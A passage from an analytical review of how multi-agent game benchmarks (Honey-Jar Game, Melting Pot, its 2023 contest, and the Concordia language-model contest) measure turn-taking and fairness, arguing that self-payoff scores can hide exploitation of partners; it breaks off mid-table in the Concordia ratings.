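With two players, a tester can spot turn-taking from who won each round. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues asked how to recognise it in larger groups in *The Coordination Gap* (2026). In their Honey-Jar Game, between two and ten agents start two steps from a jar. At each step, they all decide at once whether to move or stay, and the round ends when anyone arrives. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If several arrive together, each gets a small fixed share, but if the whole group arrives together, nobody gets anything. Agents that don't arrive also get nothing.

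Holding back is harder here than in the Battle of the Exes, where the player who gives way still gets the smaller prize. An agent that waits for another to take the honey gets 0, the same as if they all collided. In the short run, taking the last step toward the jar is never worse than waiting. An agent has reason to wait only if it expects the others to wait for it in a later round.

The benchmark is perfect alternation, in which each of the n agents wins alone exactly once in every stretch of n rounds. This is stricter than equal sharing. If two agents win in the order A, B, B, A, A, B, B, A, they win equally often but don't alternate perfectly.

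The usual measure, reward fairness, divides the smallest total reward by the largest. It takes no account of the order of wins, and the usual way to calculate it includes only agents that earned something. If two agents in a group of ten took turns and shut out the other eight, reward fairness would be a perfect 1. Papadopoulos and colleagues propose six alternation metrics to fill the gap. Each slides a window of n rounds along the record, scores every window and averages the scores. Their main metric, CALT, gives each window a score of

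(f / τ)² × (s / [n(n − 1)]),

where f is the number of different agents that reached the jar, τ is the total number of arrivals, and s is the sum, over the rounds in the window, of how many agents did not arrive. The first part falls when the same agents keep arriving, and the second falls when agents collide.

Suppose three agents play and B wins the first round, C wins the second, and A and B tie in the third. Three different agents reached the jar in a total of four arrivals, so the first part is (3/4)², or 0.5625. Two agents stayed away in the first round, two in the second and one in the third, so the second part is 5/6. Multiplying the two parts gives the window a score of 0.469, compared with 1 for perfect alternation.

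For two agents, permanent dominance scores 0.25, while the A, B, B, A pattern and a shared coin that picks a single winner each round both average about 0.63. The coin favours neither agent, so the metric is a limited measure of fairness. A low score shows that agents aren't taking regular turns, but they may still be sharing fairly in some other way.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also calculated how agents that move or stay at random would score. Two random agents capture 82% of the available reward and score 0.97 on reward-blind fairness, which is based only on how often each agent wins alone. Anyone who saw only those numbers would probably think the agents had learned to cooperate. The next table compares the CALT scores of random players with those of Q-learners that could see who won the previous round.

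| Agents | Random play | Q-learners | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.486 | 0.322 | −34% |
| 3 | 0.359 | 0.142 | −60% |
| 5 | 0.243 | 0.062 | −74% |
| 8 | 0.147 | 0.047 | −68% |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.048 | −57% |

The learners alternated less well than chance in groups of every size, though their reward fairness was often above 0.9. In one set-up with three agents, reward fairness was 0.91 but the CALT score was 0.146. With five agents, reward fairness reached 0.96. The learners' alternation scores rose early in training, when they were still trying many actions at random, then fell below chance as they settled on what they had learned. Learners without memory of the previous round did even worse in large groups. With eight agents, they scored 0.025, 83% below random play.

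CALT falls when some agents monopolise the jar, but it also falls when agents collide. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the learners as concentrating access more than chance would, yet in one of the three-agent set-ups, the agents won alone almost equally often over the whole run. Frequent collisions or long winning streaks could each produce a low CALT score alongside nearly equal wins, so a tester would want to report collisions and streaks separately.

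### What simple Q-learners can show

These learners are a good test of a fairness measure, however simple they are. If agents can score 0.96 for reward fairness while coordinating worse than random players, a high score doesn't prove that agents are taking turns. The random baseline is just as useful, because it shows how much apparent fairness arises by chance.

These results are much weaker evidence about what learning agents in general can do. Papadopoulos and colleagues used one set of learning settings and report that their agents failed, without claiming that better methods would also fail. They tried a version with a neural network in one three-agent set-up, and it scored 0.126, slightly below the simple learner's 0.134. Their pairs of agents trained for only 1,000 rounds. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla's unmodified learners needed over 100 times as many rounds to take turns reliably,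 in a game where the player who gives way receives a reward.

Memory also limits what the agents can do. It is hard to see how the memoryless learners could have alternated perfectly, although Papadopoulos and colleagues say that both kinds of learner could. Memoryless learners begin every round in the same situation, so once they stop experimenting, their fixed policies lead to the same result each time. Agents that know who won the last round can take turns in a fixed order, with B moving after A wins, C after B, and so on. But they all have to settle on the same order, and nothing in the game makes one order stand out.

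None of these experiments swapped partners after training. They show which patterns emerge among agents that learn together, but provide little evidence about whether an agent would recognise a new partner's pattern or insist on its own.

### Castes and coalitions

Santos-Lang and Homan (2025), in *MAD Chairs*, study a repeated game with too few chairs for everyone to win. In each round, players choose chairs at the same time, and a player wins only by choosing a chair that nobody else chose. With three players and two chairs, at most one player can win each round.

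Under a caste norm, the top-ranked player always gets a chair to itself, and the other two share the remaining one. Under a turn-taking norm, players keep track of who has won at whose expense, and the player with the strongest claim gets a chair to itself. Winning weakens that player's claim, so the players take turns winning. Both norms produce one winner per round, but under the caste norm the same player always wins.

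Santos-Lang and Homan hope to show that skilled players would choose to take turns, yet they find that both turn-taking and the caste norm hold up against a single player who breaks them. The winner would only lose by moving, and neither player in the crowded chair can win that round by moving alone. But if one of them moves to the winner's chair, the player left behind is alone and wins. The caste norm therefore survives only if the two low-ranked players don't cooperate. If they took turns moving, each could win half the time for as long as the top player stayed put.

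Cooperation between two players can also undermine turn-taking. Santos-Lang and Homan describe a strategy they call gaslighting, in which two players gang up on the third. One takes the chair that the norm assigns to the victim, leaving the other chair free for its ally, and the two swap roles from round to round. Each ally then wins half the rounds instead of a third, and the victim never wins. The victim's record soon makes it look unable to learn the norm, which gives others an excuse to stop reserving chairs for it.

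A tester who watched only the two allies would see them alternate perfectly. As with the tagged groups in bargaining models, fair treatment within a group doesn't show how its members treat outsiders. The victim can fight back by taking the chair meant for the weaker ally, which gives that ally a reason to change sides.

### Winning by not adapting

A stubborn player can get its way without an ally if its partner learns. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulated several kinds of player, with no human participants, in symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, which they call Battle of the Sexes, with the usual payoffs of 3 and 2. One player was an ordinary Q-learner. Another, the Learning Human, also learned from experience but weighed gains and losses in a way psychologists have observed in people. A third, the Aware Human, knew the payoffs and never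 learned.

The Aware Human assumes its partner will make the best reply to whatever it chooses, which here means going to the same concert. It therefore always chooses its own favourite, whatever the partner has done so far.

This player got its favourite outcome from every learner that had no memory of earlier rounds, much as Littman and Stone's Bully did in chicken. When two of these players met, each insisted on its own favourite forever and both got 0. Waldner and colleagues found the same pattern in their own version of chicken.

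Once learning partners had adapted, this player would match them almost every time, so in a benchmark full of such partners it would appear to fit in with everyone. A tester could detect this by checking which player changed its behaviour before they matched.

Giving the learners a memory of the last two rounds changed some results. In some pairings, both players ended up choosing each concert half the time. They could have been taking turns perfectly, which would give them 2.5 each on average, or choosing independently at random, which would give them 1.25. To tell which, a tester needs the sequence of choices or the payoffs as well as the frequencies. Under one model of the Learning Human's expectations, the Learning Human and a Q-learner reached this half-and-half pattern when the Learning Human sat first, but settled on a single concert when the Q-learner sat first.

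### Following a convention that favours someone else

An agent that gives way isn't necessarily generous either. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) gave an early demonstration with 24 agents that ate berries in a grid world. Each agent got 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other. The agents belonged to four equal groups with different favourites. They could replant berries in another colour, and berries ripened faster when more of the field was the same colour, so every agent gained if they all agreed on one.

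The agents learned only from their own rewards, each with its own neural network and no explicit planning. They still established conventions and sometimes switched between them, and some agents helped to spread a colour that wasn't their favourite. Conventions were hard to start because a few agents planting one colour make little difference to how fast it ripens. Agents also had an incentive to free-ride, since replanting berries took time they could have spent eating.

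An agent can have a selfish reason to help plant another group's colour. If it can find only 10 of its favourite berries in a mixed field, it gets 20 points. If the whole field is planted in another colour and it can find 30 berries, it gets 30 points. An agent whose favourite is that colour gets 60 points from 30 berries, so planting a single colour leaves everyone better off but gives members of one group twice as many points as everyone else.

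## What Melting Pot's held-out populations measure

Agents that take turns with familiar partners may behave differently among strangers. Melting Pot tests this in games that range from pure competition to pure coordination, including the berry-planting game that Köster and colleagues studied. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced Melting Pot in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, with 21 games and about 85 tests. Its main score is the average payoff of the agents being tested, so in a bargaining problem, the agent that takes the most from partners who give way scores highest.

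### How a test works

Each test, called a scenario, puts a background population of unfamiliar agents into a substrate, the game's physical world, including its map, objects and rules. Developers can train their own agents on the substrate by any method and for as long as they like, but not with the background population.

The tested agents' policies stay fixed during a test. An agent can still respond to its partners, because it has a short-term memory of the current game. The tests come in three main kinds:

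- In visitor mode, the strangers outnumber the tested agents (which Leibo and colleagues call the "focal population"). Many of these tests check whether a newcomer can notice the local convention and follow it.
- In resident mode, the tested agents outnumber the strangers. These tests usually check whether the way the tested agents cooperate survives a few unfamiliar arrivals.
- In universalisation mode, there are no strangers, and copies of one tested agent fill every seat.

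Leibo and colleagues use the example of a company that makes self-driving cars to explain the need for both visitors and residents. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so the cars have to drive well in either case.

Most of the strangers were themselves trained, often with artificial rewards. For example, a designer can produce a partner that always chooses Bach by rewarding it only for that choice. For more complicated partners, such as one that cleans a river only while others are cleaning, designers train several simple behaviours and write a short program that switches between them.

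Melting Pot's version of symmetric Bach or Stravinsky has eight players, four in each seat. They walk around collecting Bach and Stravinsky tokens, and when two players from different seats interact, the mix of tokens each player holds determines that player's choice. A player with three Bach tokens and one Stravinsky token gets the average payoff of someone who chooses Bach three times in four.

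### A score that leaves out the partners

If m of the N players in a scenario are tested agents, the score is

(1/m) × Σ cᵢ E[Rᵢ],

where the sum runs over all N players. Rᵢ is player i's total reward in the game, and E averages it over chance events and over the agents that might fill each seat. The weight cᵢ is 1 for a tested agent and 0 for a stranger, so the strangers' rewards don't count.

Suppose an agent plays symmetric Bach or Stravinsky repeatedly, with one partner at a time, in the role that prefers Stravinsky. Half its partners always choose Bach. The other half are followers, who match the agent's choice. The table gives average payoffs per round for four policies, ignoring the few rounds an agent might need to work out which kind of partner it has.

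| Policy | With stubborn partners | With followers | Score | Partners' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the best reply to each partner | 2 | 3 | **2.5** | 2.5 |
| Yield to the stubborn, alternate with followers | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| Always alternate | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Always insist on Stravinsky | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

The first two policies coordinate equally well. Both match every partner in every round, and the two players' payoffs always add up to 5. They differ only in how they treat followers. The best responder takes the better outcome every time because followers allow it, while the second agent shares it with them. Sharing lowers the second agent's score by a quarter of a point, so the best responder ranks first.

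The always-insisting agent comes last only because half its partners are stubborn. Like Littman and Stone's Bully, it does better among partners who yield. If nine in ten were followers, it would score 2.7 and rise to second place.

Resident mode has a different limitation in that its score can't distinguish turn-taking from dominance. The tested agents mostly meet one another, and the score averages over all of them. Each matched pair averages 2.5 whether the agents take turns or always choose Bach.

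Universalisation mode exposes an agent that always insists on its own favourite, because its copies in the other seat insist on theirs and everyone gets 0. But an agent that chooses Bach from either seat gets the maximum average of 2.5, even though the players in one seat always get 3 and those in the other always get 2.

### Exploiters and the right way to play

Leibo and colleagues describe what a tested agent should do in each scenario. It should usually adapt when the strangers are stubborn. In the berry game, for example, four tested agents who prefer red berries visit twelve strangers who plant green. The visitors should give up on red, because persisting would make everyone worse off. When the tested agents are the residents and a single stranger keeps planting green, they should zap it with a beam that interrupts its planting. The right response to the same difference in taste depends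 on who is in the majority.

When the strangers are generous, the rational response is to take advantage of them. In chicken, a visitor should never swerve if the other players always do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a visitor should defect against partners who always cooperate. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, so a visitor should stay and eat apples if the strangers do the cleaning.

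To put scores on a common scale, Leibo and colleagues used two reference agents in each scenario. One acted at random. The other, an "exploiter", practised with that scenario's strangers for up to a billion steps and learned only from its own reward. They then rescaled the results so that the worst agent in each scenario scored 0 and the best scored 1. The worst and best were often the random agent and the exploiter, so a score near 1 usually means that an agent earned almost as much reward as a selfish one that had practised with the same strangers.

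In the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners who always cooperate, the exploiter earned 55.7 and the random agent 1.9. An agent trained on its own reward with A3C, a standard method, earned 30.9, or 0.54 on the common scale. A3C agents trained to maximise all players' average reward earned 5.7, or 0.07. In universalisation mode, the agents trained on their own reward earned 7.1, while those trained on the average reward earned 19.1. The agents trained on the average reward did better as a group but scored far lower in the visitor test because they didn't exploit their cooperative partners.

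Exploiters' scores aren't a reliable upper limit. In some competitive games, the strangers were too strong for an exploiter to learn from. In other games, exploiters did badly because they were selfish. For example, among free riders in Clean Up, who never clean, the exploiters earned nothing, while one group of agents trained on shared reward earned 28.4.

### Cooperative agents among strangers in 2021

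Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three methods, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. With each method, they trained agents on their own rewards and, except in purely competitive games, also trained agents they call "prosocial" on the group's average reward. The next table gives the average rewards for two of the methods in Bach or Stravinsky and the Stag Hunt. In the Stag Hunt, two players who hunt stag together get 4 each, anyone who hunts hare gets 2, and a player who hunts stag alone gets 0.

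| | A3C, own reward | A3C, shared reward | OPRE, own reward | OPRE, shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach or Stravinsky, self-play | 10.8 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Visiting Bach pickers | 8.3 | 1.9 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| Visiting Stravinsky pickers | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Stag Hunt, self-play | 29.8 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| Visiting stag hunters | 34.2 | 20.9 | 34.1 | 16.4 |
| Visiting hare hunters | 28.6 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 2.4 |

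The shared-reward agents did about as well as the others or better in self-play, but much worse with strangers. Among Bach pickers and hare hunters, they earned little more than agents that acted at random. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the agents having learned only to cooperate, which let defectors exploit them.

That explanation fits the Prisoner's Dilemma better than it fits these two games. The strangers in Bach or Stravinsky always choose the same concert. They aren't defectors, and they lose as much from a mismatch as the visitor does. A hare hunter gets 2 from an encounter whatever the other player does, so it doesn't gain directly from a visitor's failed stag hunt. The shared-reward agents also fell behind among strangers who hunted stag, where there was nobody to exploit them.

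Incompatible habits are a more likely cause, perhaps combined with poor individual skills. An agent that learns from the whole group's reward gets credit for its partners' work, so it may learn to leave the work to them. Leibo and colleagues mention this "lazy agent" problem as a general difficulty with shared rewards. It might not show in self-play if enough other agents are doing the work, but this is a guess without a record of what the agents did.

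The own-reward agents' success with Bach pickers isn't good evidence of adaptability either. The A3C agents earned 56% of what the exploiter earned among Bach pickers but only 26% among Stravinsky pickers, seemingly because they settled on Bach in training and mostly stuck to it. Each method had only one training run per game, and another run might have settled on Stravinsky and produced the opposite pattern.

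In Clean Up, only the shared-reward agents learned anything useful in self-play. They earned 36.9, 72.8 and 188.6 with A3C, OPRE and V-MPO, while the own-reward agents earned 0 with all three, because nobody kept the river clean. But the picture changed when the agents visited strangers who did the cleaning:

| Visiting strangers who clean | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 91.5 | 330.6 | 280.5 |
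| Shared reward | 380.3 | 290.7 | 354.5 |

Agents that earned nothing among themselves could earn around 300 at the strangers' expense, and with OPRE they outscored their cooperative counterparts. It would be hard to tell from their scores as visitors that a group of only these agents would earn nothing.

### What happened to the partners

Leibo and colleagues were aware that their main score leaves out the effect on others, and they proposed two additional measures. One is the strangers' average reward. The other measures how equally the strangers' rewards are spread. For k strangers with rewards r₁ to rₖ, counting any negative reward as zero, it is

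1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2k Σᵢ rᵢ).

This equals 1 if every stranger gets the same positive reward, and it falls as the rewards become more unequal.

They applied both measures to the 2021 agents, leaving out purely competitive games and resident-mode tests. On average, strangers earned more alongside shared-reward agents. The main exceptions were the cooking and chemistry games, where these agents hadn't learned to do their share of the work. Equality among the strangers usually didn't decrease.

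In Chicken, by contrast, the shared-reward agents raised the strangers' average reward enormously but made their rewards slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues think this is because the agents swerved, which benefited any stranger who met one and drove straight, but there weren't enough agents for every stranger to meet one. On this explanation, the extra inequality was a side effect of the agents' generosity, and a tester who saw only the equality measure might have blamed them for it.

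That measure can also miss a bully. If an agent insists on its own favourite with a population of followers, every follower gets 2 while the agent gets 3. The measure still shows perfect equality because it doesn't compare the followers' rewards with the agent's.

Adding the strangers' average reward helps, but averages can still hide unequal splits. In the four-policy example, the best responder gets 2 to its partners' 3 when they are stubborn, and 3 to their 2 when they yield, so both sides average 2.5 and the agent looks fair. The agent that shares with followers looks less fair, at 2.25 to its partners' 2.75, because it doesn't make up its losses to stubborn partners by taking from the others. To see this, a tester would need to report both sides' payoffs separately for each type of partner.

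### Melting Pot 2.0

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. It also changed a rule that had penalized players for yielding. In the original version, the player who got less from an encounter usually sat out the next 200 of the game's 1,000 steps. A player who yielded in Bach or Stravinsky therefore lost playing time as well as the extra point. In the new version, both players leave briefly after each encounter.

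The new version also gives players explicit roles, such as "Bach fan" and "Stravinsky fan". A tester can place a Bach fan among Bach pickers and then among Stravinsky pickers, to see whether it follows a convention that goes against its interests.

A tester could also use roles to check whether an agent behaves the same way after swapping seats. Agapiou and colleagues trained separate agents for each role, and each agent always played the same one, so their experiments don't allow this comparison. In the 2021 experiments, each agent had trained in both seats. The new protocol does let developers submit a single agent for both roles, so the suite itself allows the comparison.

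A new two-player version of Bach or Stravinsky has partners much like those in the four-policy example. The tested agent meets eight of them in separate tests:

- Two stubbornly choose their own favourite, and the agent should yield.
- Two always choose the agent's favourite, and the agent should go along.
- Two copy the agent's previous choice, and the agent "can stick to their preference".
- Two take turns, one switching after every encounter and the other after every three, and the agent should alternate with them.

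An agent that cares only about its own payoff would follow all of this advice. It would even alternate with the turn-takers, because they switch on a fixed schedule no matter what it does.

Sharing with the copiers is hard because a copier is always one encounter behind. If the agent switches every time, the two never match. If it switches every ten encounters, they match nine times in ten and the agent averages 2.25, compared with 3 for always choosing its favourite. An agent that shares fairly therefore gives up more with copiers than it would with partners who matched it at once.

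Some of the 2021 results changed in the new version. Shared-reward agents still did worse overall, but they now performed best in the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, as well as in Clean Up. The partners, rules and training settings had all changed, so we can't tell which of these changes caused the new results. The results suggest that the earlier failures weren't an inevitable result of learning to cooperate.

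The common scale can still be misleading. In Coins, a game much like the Coin Game that Stastny and colleagues used, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent looked successful by comparison. But when Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

### Is one selfish score enough?

The designers say they use the tested agents' average reward as the primary score mainly because researchers need a clear number for comparing methods, and other obvious candidates don't work across such a wide range of games. The total reward of all the players, for instance, is always zero in a purely competitive game. Both papers recommend also looking at the effects on partners before using an agent in practice.

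The point about total reward is correct, but it is only a reason not to replace the main score with the total. A tester could still publish the partners' rewards alongside the main score. They would add a great deal of information in a bargaining problem, though none in a purely competitive game. The total would be a poor substitute in a bargaining problem, since it is 5 for both of the top two policies in the example.

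Researchers can easily leave out measures that are only recommended. Agapiou and colleagues' own summary and learning curves show the tested agents' rewards. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also reports only rewards for the six Melting Pot games it uses. It gives no separate figures for partners and no measure of equality, so readers can't tell how well the partners did or how evenly rewards were shared. One paper isn't enough to show how common this omission is.

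In chicken, Wang and colleagues' method scored 34, while its three rivals scored between 20 and 27. The researchers credit its ability to switch between cooperating and betraying, and say that the rivals generally settled into mutual cooperation. In Melting Pot's version of chicken, two players who both swerve get 3 each. If only one swerves, that player gets 2 and the other gets 5. Players who took turns driving straight would therefore average 3.5 each, more than if they always swerved. The agent may have switched as part of a fair arrangement like this or to exploit partners who swerved, and the partners' rewards would help show which.

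A better defence of the selfish score is that it can favour decent behaviour if enough of the strangers punish greed. Melting Pot includes "grim reciprocators", who cooperate until someone betrays them and then betray everyone for the rest of the game. In the 2022 Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two betrayers get 1 each, and someone who betrays a cooperator gets 5. Over a long two-player game, an agent that always betrays averages about 5 with unconditional cooperators and about 1 with grim reciprocators, while one that always cooperates averages 3 with both. Always betraying scores higher than always cooperating only if more than half of these partners are unconditional cooperators. Agapiou and colleagues warn that an agent that tests whether it can exploit a stranger may lose that partner's cooperation for good.

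This protection was weak in 2021. Among reciprocators who forgave one betrayal, A3C agents trained on their own reward earned 52.3, and those trained on shared reward earned 8.7. Among reciprocators who forgave none, the figures were 32.9 and 9.1. Less forgiving partners reduced the selfish agents' advantage but left them far ahead. The old rules probably helped the selfish agents, because a player who betrayed a cooperator stayed in the game and kept its tokens while its victim sat out.

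The two-player version of Bach or Stravinsky has no partner that punishes an agent for taking too much. Suppose we replace the stubborn half of the partners in the four-policy example with partners who take turns until the agent denies them a turn, and then choose Bach forever. An agent that insists on Stravinsky until it meets resistance now averages 3 with followers and 2 with the new partners, or 2.5 overall. An agent that always alternates also averages 2.5. If more than half the partners were of the new kind, alternating would score higher.

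A selfish agent would then have good reason to take turns, so a high score might reflect caution rather than fairness. The followers would still help to distinguish caution from fairness, because an agent that recognises a follower has no punishment to fear. Discs that were safe to claim served a similar purpose for Isoni and colleagues.

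## What contest winners' scores reflected

In 2023, a group that included several of Melting Pot's designers used the suite to run a public contest with $10,000 in prizes. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, meaning the sum of all players' payoffs. The organizers chose scenarios where an agent could do well for itself while raising that sum, but they ranked teams by Melting Pot's usual score, the tested agents' average payoff.

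The contest's four games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Clean Up, the berry-planting game and Territory. In Territory, nine players start in separate rooms and earn points by claiming walls. They can also break into other rooms and permanently remove each other from the game.

Teams practised on 22 public scenarios. The organisers then ranked them on 51 held-out scenarios, running each one 80 times. A score of 0 matched the worst of the agents published with *Melting Pot 2.0*, and a score of 1 matched the best. Eight of the 23 teams in the final scored above 1.

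The held-out scenarios weren't entirely new to the teams, who for ten days could adjust their agents using scores from 12 of the 51. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the final scenarios resembled the public ones too closely.

### Agents that recognised their own copies

The winning team didn't train its agents. It wrote separate rules for each game and refined them by watching how the agents did:

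- In Clean Up, the agents line up along a wall. After 35 steps, the two nearest the river start cleaning and the rest eat apples. The cleaners switch to eating when the water looks clean or they see enough other players in it.
- In the berry game, they turn other berries red and zap any green player within range.
- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they collect the red tokens that stand for betrayal, unless they can see only green ones.
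- In Territory, each agent opens with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots, and treats any neighbour that does something else as a stranger. From step 70, the agents break into other rooms, and they attack any strangers they can reach.

The opening sequence in Territory is a secret handshake. Private conventions usually hurt agents in cross-play, but this one helped them because they could use it to identify whom to attack. Trivedi and colleagues describe one run in which two tested agents killed the only stranger and then shared the territory.

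In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the team called rookie similarly hoped its agents would cooperate with each other and often betray strangers, but it had trouble telling teammates from strangers. MeltingTeam also considered this ideal, but it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone because it couldn't easily identify strangers and because cooperation generally earned more than constant betrayal.

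An agent can raise its score by cooperating with its copies and betraying strangers. Suppose five of eight players are copies of one agent, the other three always cooperate, and all players meet equally often. The usual payoffs are 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 5 for betraying a cooperator. A copy that always cooperates averages 3 points per meeting. If it cooperates with the other four copies but betrays the three strangers, it averages about 3.9, and the strangers get nothing from those meetings.

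Trivedi and colleagues also recorded the strangers' payoffs, which didn't affect the ranking. Among the top 12 teams, the highest earners often left strangers badly off, especially if they used hand-written rules. The organisers concluded that using several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial play.

### Inferring abilities from scores

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, asked which abilities lay behind the entries' scores. Their method works as follows:

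1. Start with 16 demands, such as reciprocity and forgiveness, that the contest's organisers had marked as present or absent in each scenario.
2. Remove duplicates. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism, for example, appeared in exactly the same scenarios, so only time pressure stayed.
3. Keep only demands that went with lower scores, since a demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: prosocial newcomers, visiting, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.
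4. Average each entry's scores over blocks of five runs, rescale them to lie between 0 and 1, and fit a statistical model to four fifths of the results. Use the remaining fifth to test its predictions.

The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and narrows it as data come in. It gives each entry seven abilities, θ₁ to θ₇, and a single "base chance", ρ. The expected score is the product of seven factors, one for each demand. Each factor is the matching θ if the scenario has that demand and ρ if it doesn't.

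The appendix gives estimates for every entry, including some whose scores the model predicted too poorly for Tešić and colleagues to interpret. Here are five of the estimates, with 94% intervals. Team 1 won the contest.

| Entry | Base chance | Convention following | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1, entry 3 | 0.837 (0.831–0.842) | 0.570 (0.517–0.622) | 0.416 (0.379–0.452) |
| Team 2, entry 6 | 0.853 (0.846–0.859) | 0.351 (0.310–0.395) | 0.538 (0.487–0.589) |
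| Team 5, entry 8 | 0.808 (0.802–0.813) | 0.674 (0.623–0.725) | 0.633 (0.589–0.681) |
| Team 8, entry 18 | 0.791 (0.785–0.796) | 0.378 (0.342–0.416) | 0.664 (0.617–0.711) |
| Team 11, entry 24 | 0.743 (0.732–0.754) | 0.638 (0.530–0.751) | 0.668 (0.567–0.775) |

Higher-scoring entries tended to have higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries had more of the abilities that sound cooperative. The winner's interval for reciprocity lies entirely below those of the other four. The pattern has exceptions, as Team 8 did poorly on convention following, and the winner's estimate for visiting was 0.974 (0.933–1.000), far above the others in the table.

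Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation. They found high base chances both in entries that had learned their behaviour and in the winning entry, whose behaviour was written by hand.

### Do the profiles support that conclusion?

Under Tešić and colleagues' formula, an entry's expected score in a scenario with no demand present is ρ⁷, because all seven factors equal the base chance, ρ. With one demand present, it is ρ⁶θ. The base chance is easy to misread because they describe ρ itself as the entry's probability of success when no demand is present. The next table applies these formulas to the estimates above.

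| Entry | No demands | Only convention following | Only reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1, entry 3 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Team 2, entry 6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Team 5, entry 8 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Team 8, entry 18 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Team 11, entry 24 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

An entry can therefore have more of an ability than the winner and still score lower in scenarios that require it. Team 11's reciprocity estimate is much higher than the winner's, but its expected score is lower when a scenario requires reciprocity. Its estimate mostly shows that its score fell little from its own weak performance elsewhere. Teams 2, 5 and 8, however, overtake the winner when reciprocity is the only demand. This supports part of the conclusion, since the winner's lead over these entries did not reflect general superiority.

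The way Tešić and colleagues selected demands weakens the rest of their analysis. Because they kept only demands that went with lower scores, entries were bound to do worse on average where those demands were present. They also dropped six demands that weren't duplicates. A scenario that required one of those six and none of the seven they kept counts as having no demands, so a high base chance may partly reflect cooperative skills that the model left out.

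A team's base chance may also reflect which game its entry was good at. The top two teams did very well in some games and very badly in others, and the model doesn't account for the game. If a team's best game had few of the seven demands, its base chance would rise. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and they also acknowledge that some demands appeared in too few scenarios to distinguish the entries.

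The names of the abilities can also mislead, because the model infers each ability from the tested agents' own payoffs. A high "forgiveness" estimate means only that an entry received high payoffs in scenarios where the organisers thought forgiveness would help. The winner's estimate is 0.803 (0.649–0.966), but its published rules for the Prisoner's Dilemma don't depend on how a partner has behaved, so it can't forgive or retaliate in that game. The winner also has a high estimate for visiting, which an agent could get either by exploiting its hosts or by adopting their customs.

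None of these estimates measures how fairly an entry divided gains, because the model does not include the strangers' payoffs. The payoffs that Trivedi and colleagues recorded are more direct evidence that high-scoring agents often did little for their partners.

### Language-model agents in the Concordia contest

Many of the same organisers ran a successor contest in 2024 for agents built on language models. Their proposal, *The Concordia Contest*, was to test skills including negotiation, reciprocity, compromise and promise-keeping, with unfamiliar partners in held-out scenarios. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports the results.

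Twenty-five teams submitted agents. Each team wrote the code that managed its agent's memory and wrote its prompts to the language model, but all had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. This stopped richer teams from buying an advantage. The agents described their intended actions in ordinary language, and a program called the Game Master determined what happened.

The 14 held-out scenarios came from five settings:

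- friends choosing a pub
- merchants haggling over fruit
- workers deciding whether to strike
- villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show playing games such as chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The pub setting is similar to the two friends' concert problem because each player has a favourite pub but also wants company.

The paper proposes an ideal score based on the proportion of agents in a scenario that play cooperative strategies together. This avoids having to compare one player's payoffs with another's. In the contest, the organisers instead scored agents by their own payoffs. They reasoned that, by design, an agent could do well in their scenarios only by finding opportunities for mutual gain.

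But an agent can find such an opportunity and keep nearly all the gain. Suppose a seller paid 2 coins for a basket of fruit that a buyer values at 5. Any price in between produces a total gain of 3. A price of 3.5 splits it equally, while a price of 4.5 gives the seller 2.5 and the buyer 0.5. Like Bully in chicken, a seller who insists on 4.5 earns more than one who settles for 3.5 if more than 60% of buyers give in. The ideal score might not detect this either, because both players cooperate by making a deal.

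The organisers defined negotiation scenarios as those where agents must communicate to achieve "the best outcome possible for themselves". They didn't ask negotiators to split gains evenly.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible. Only five entries clearly beat a baseline called the rational agent. Average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour. These results are weak evidence about current language models, which are far more capable than Gemma 2.

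### A leader that finished last

The organisers ranked the entries with Elo ratings, a system from chess that rewards a player for beating others, especially highly rated ones. They first tested every entry with partners they had designed, then had the top five and the baseline play with one another.

| Entry | First-stage rating | Final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
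| Super agent | 1566 | 1476 |
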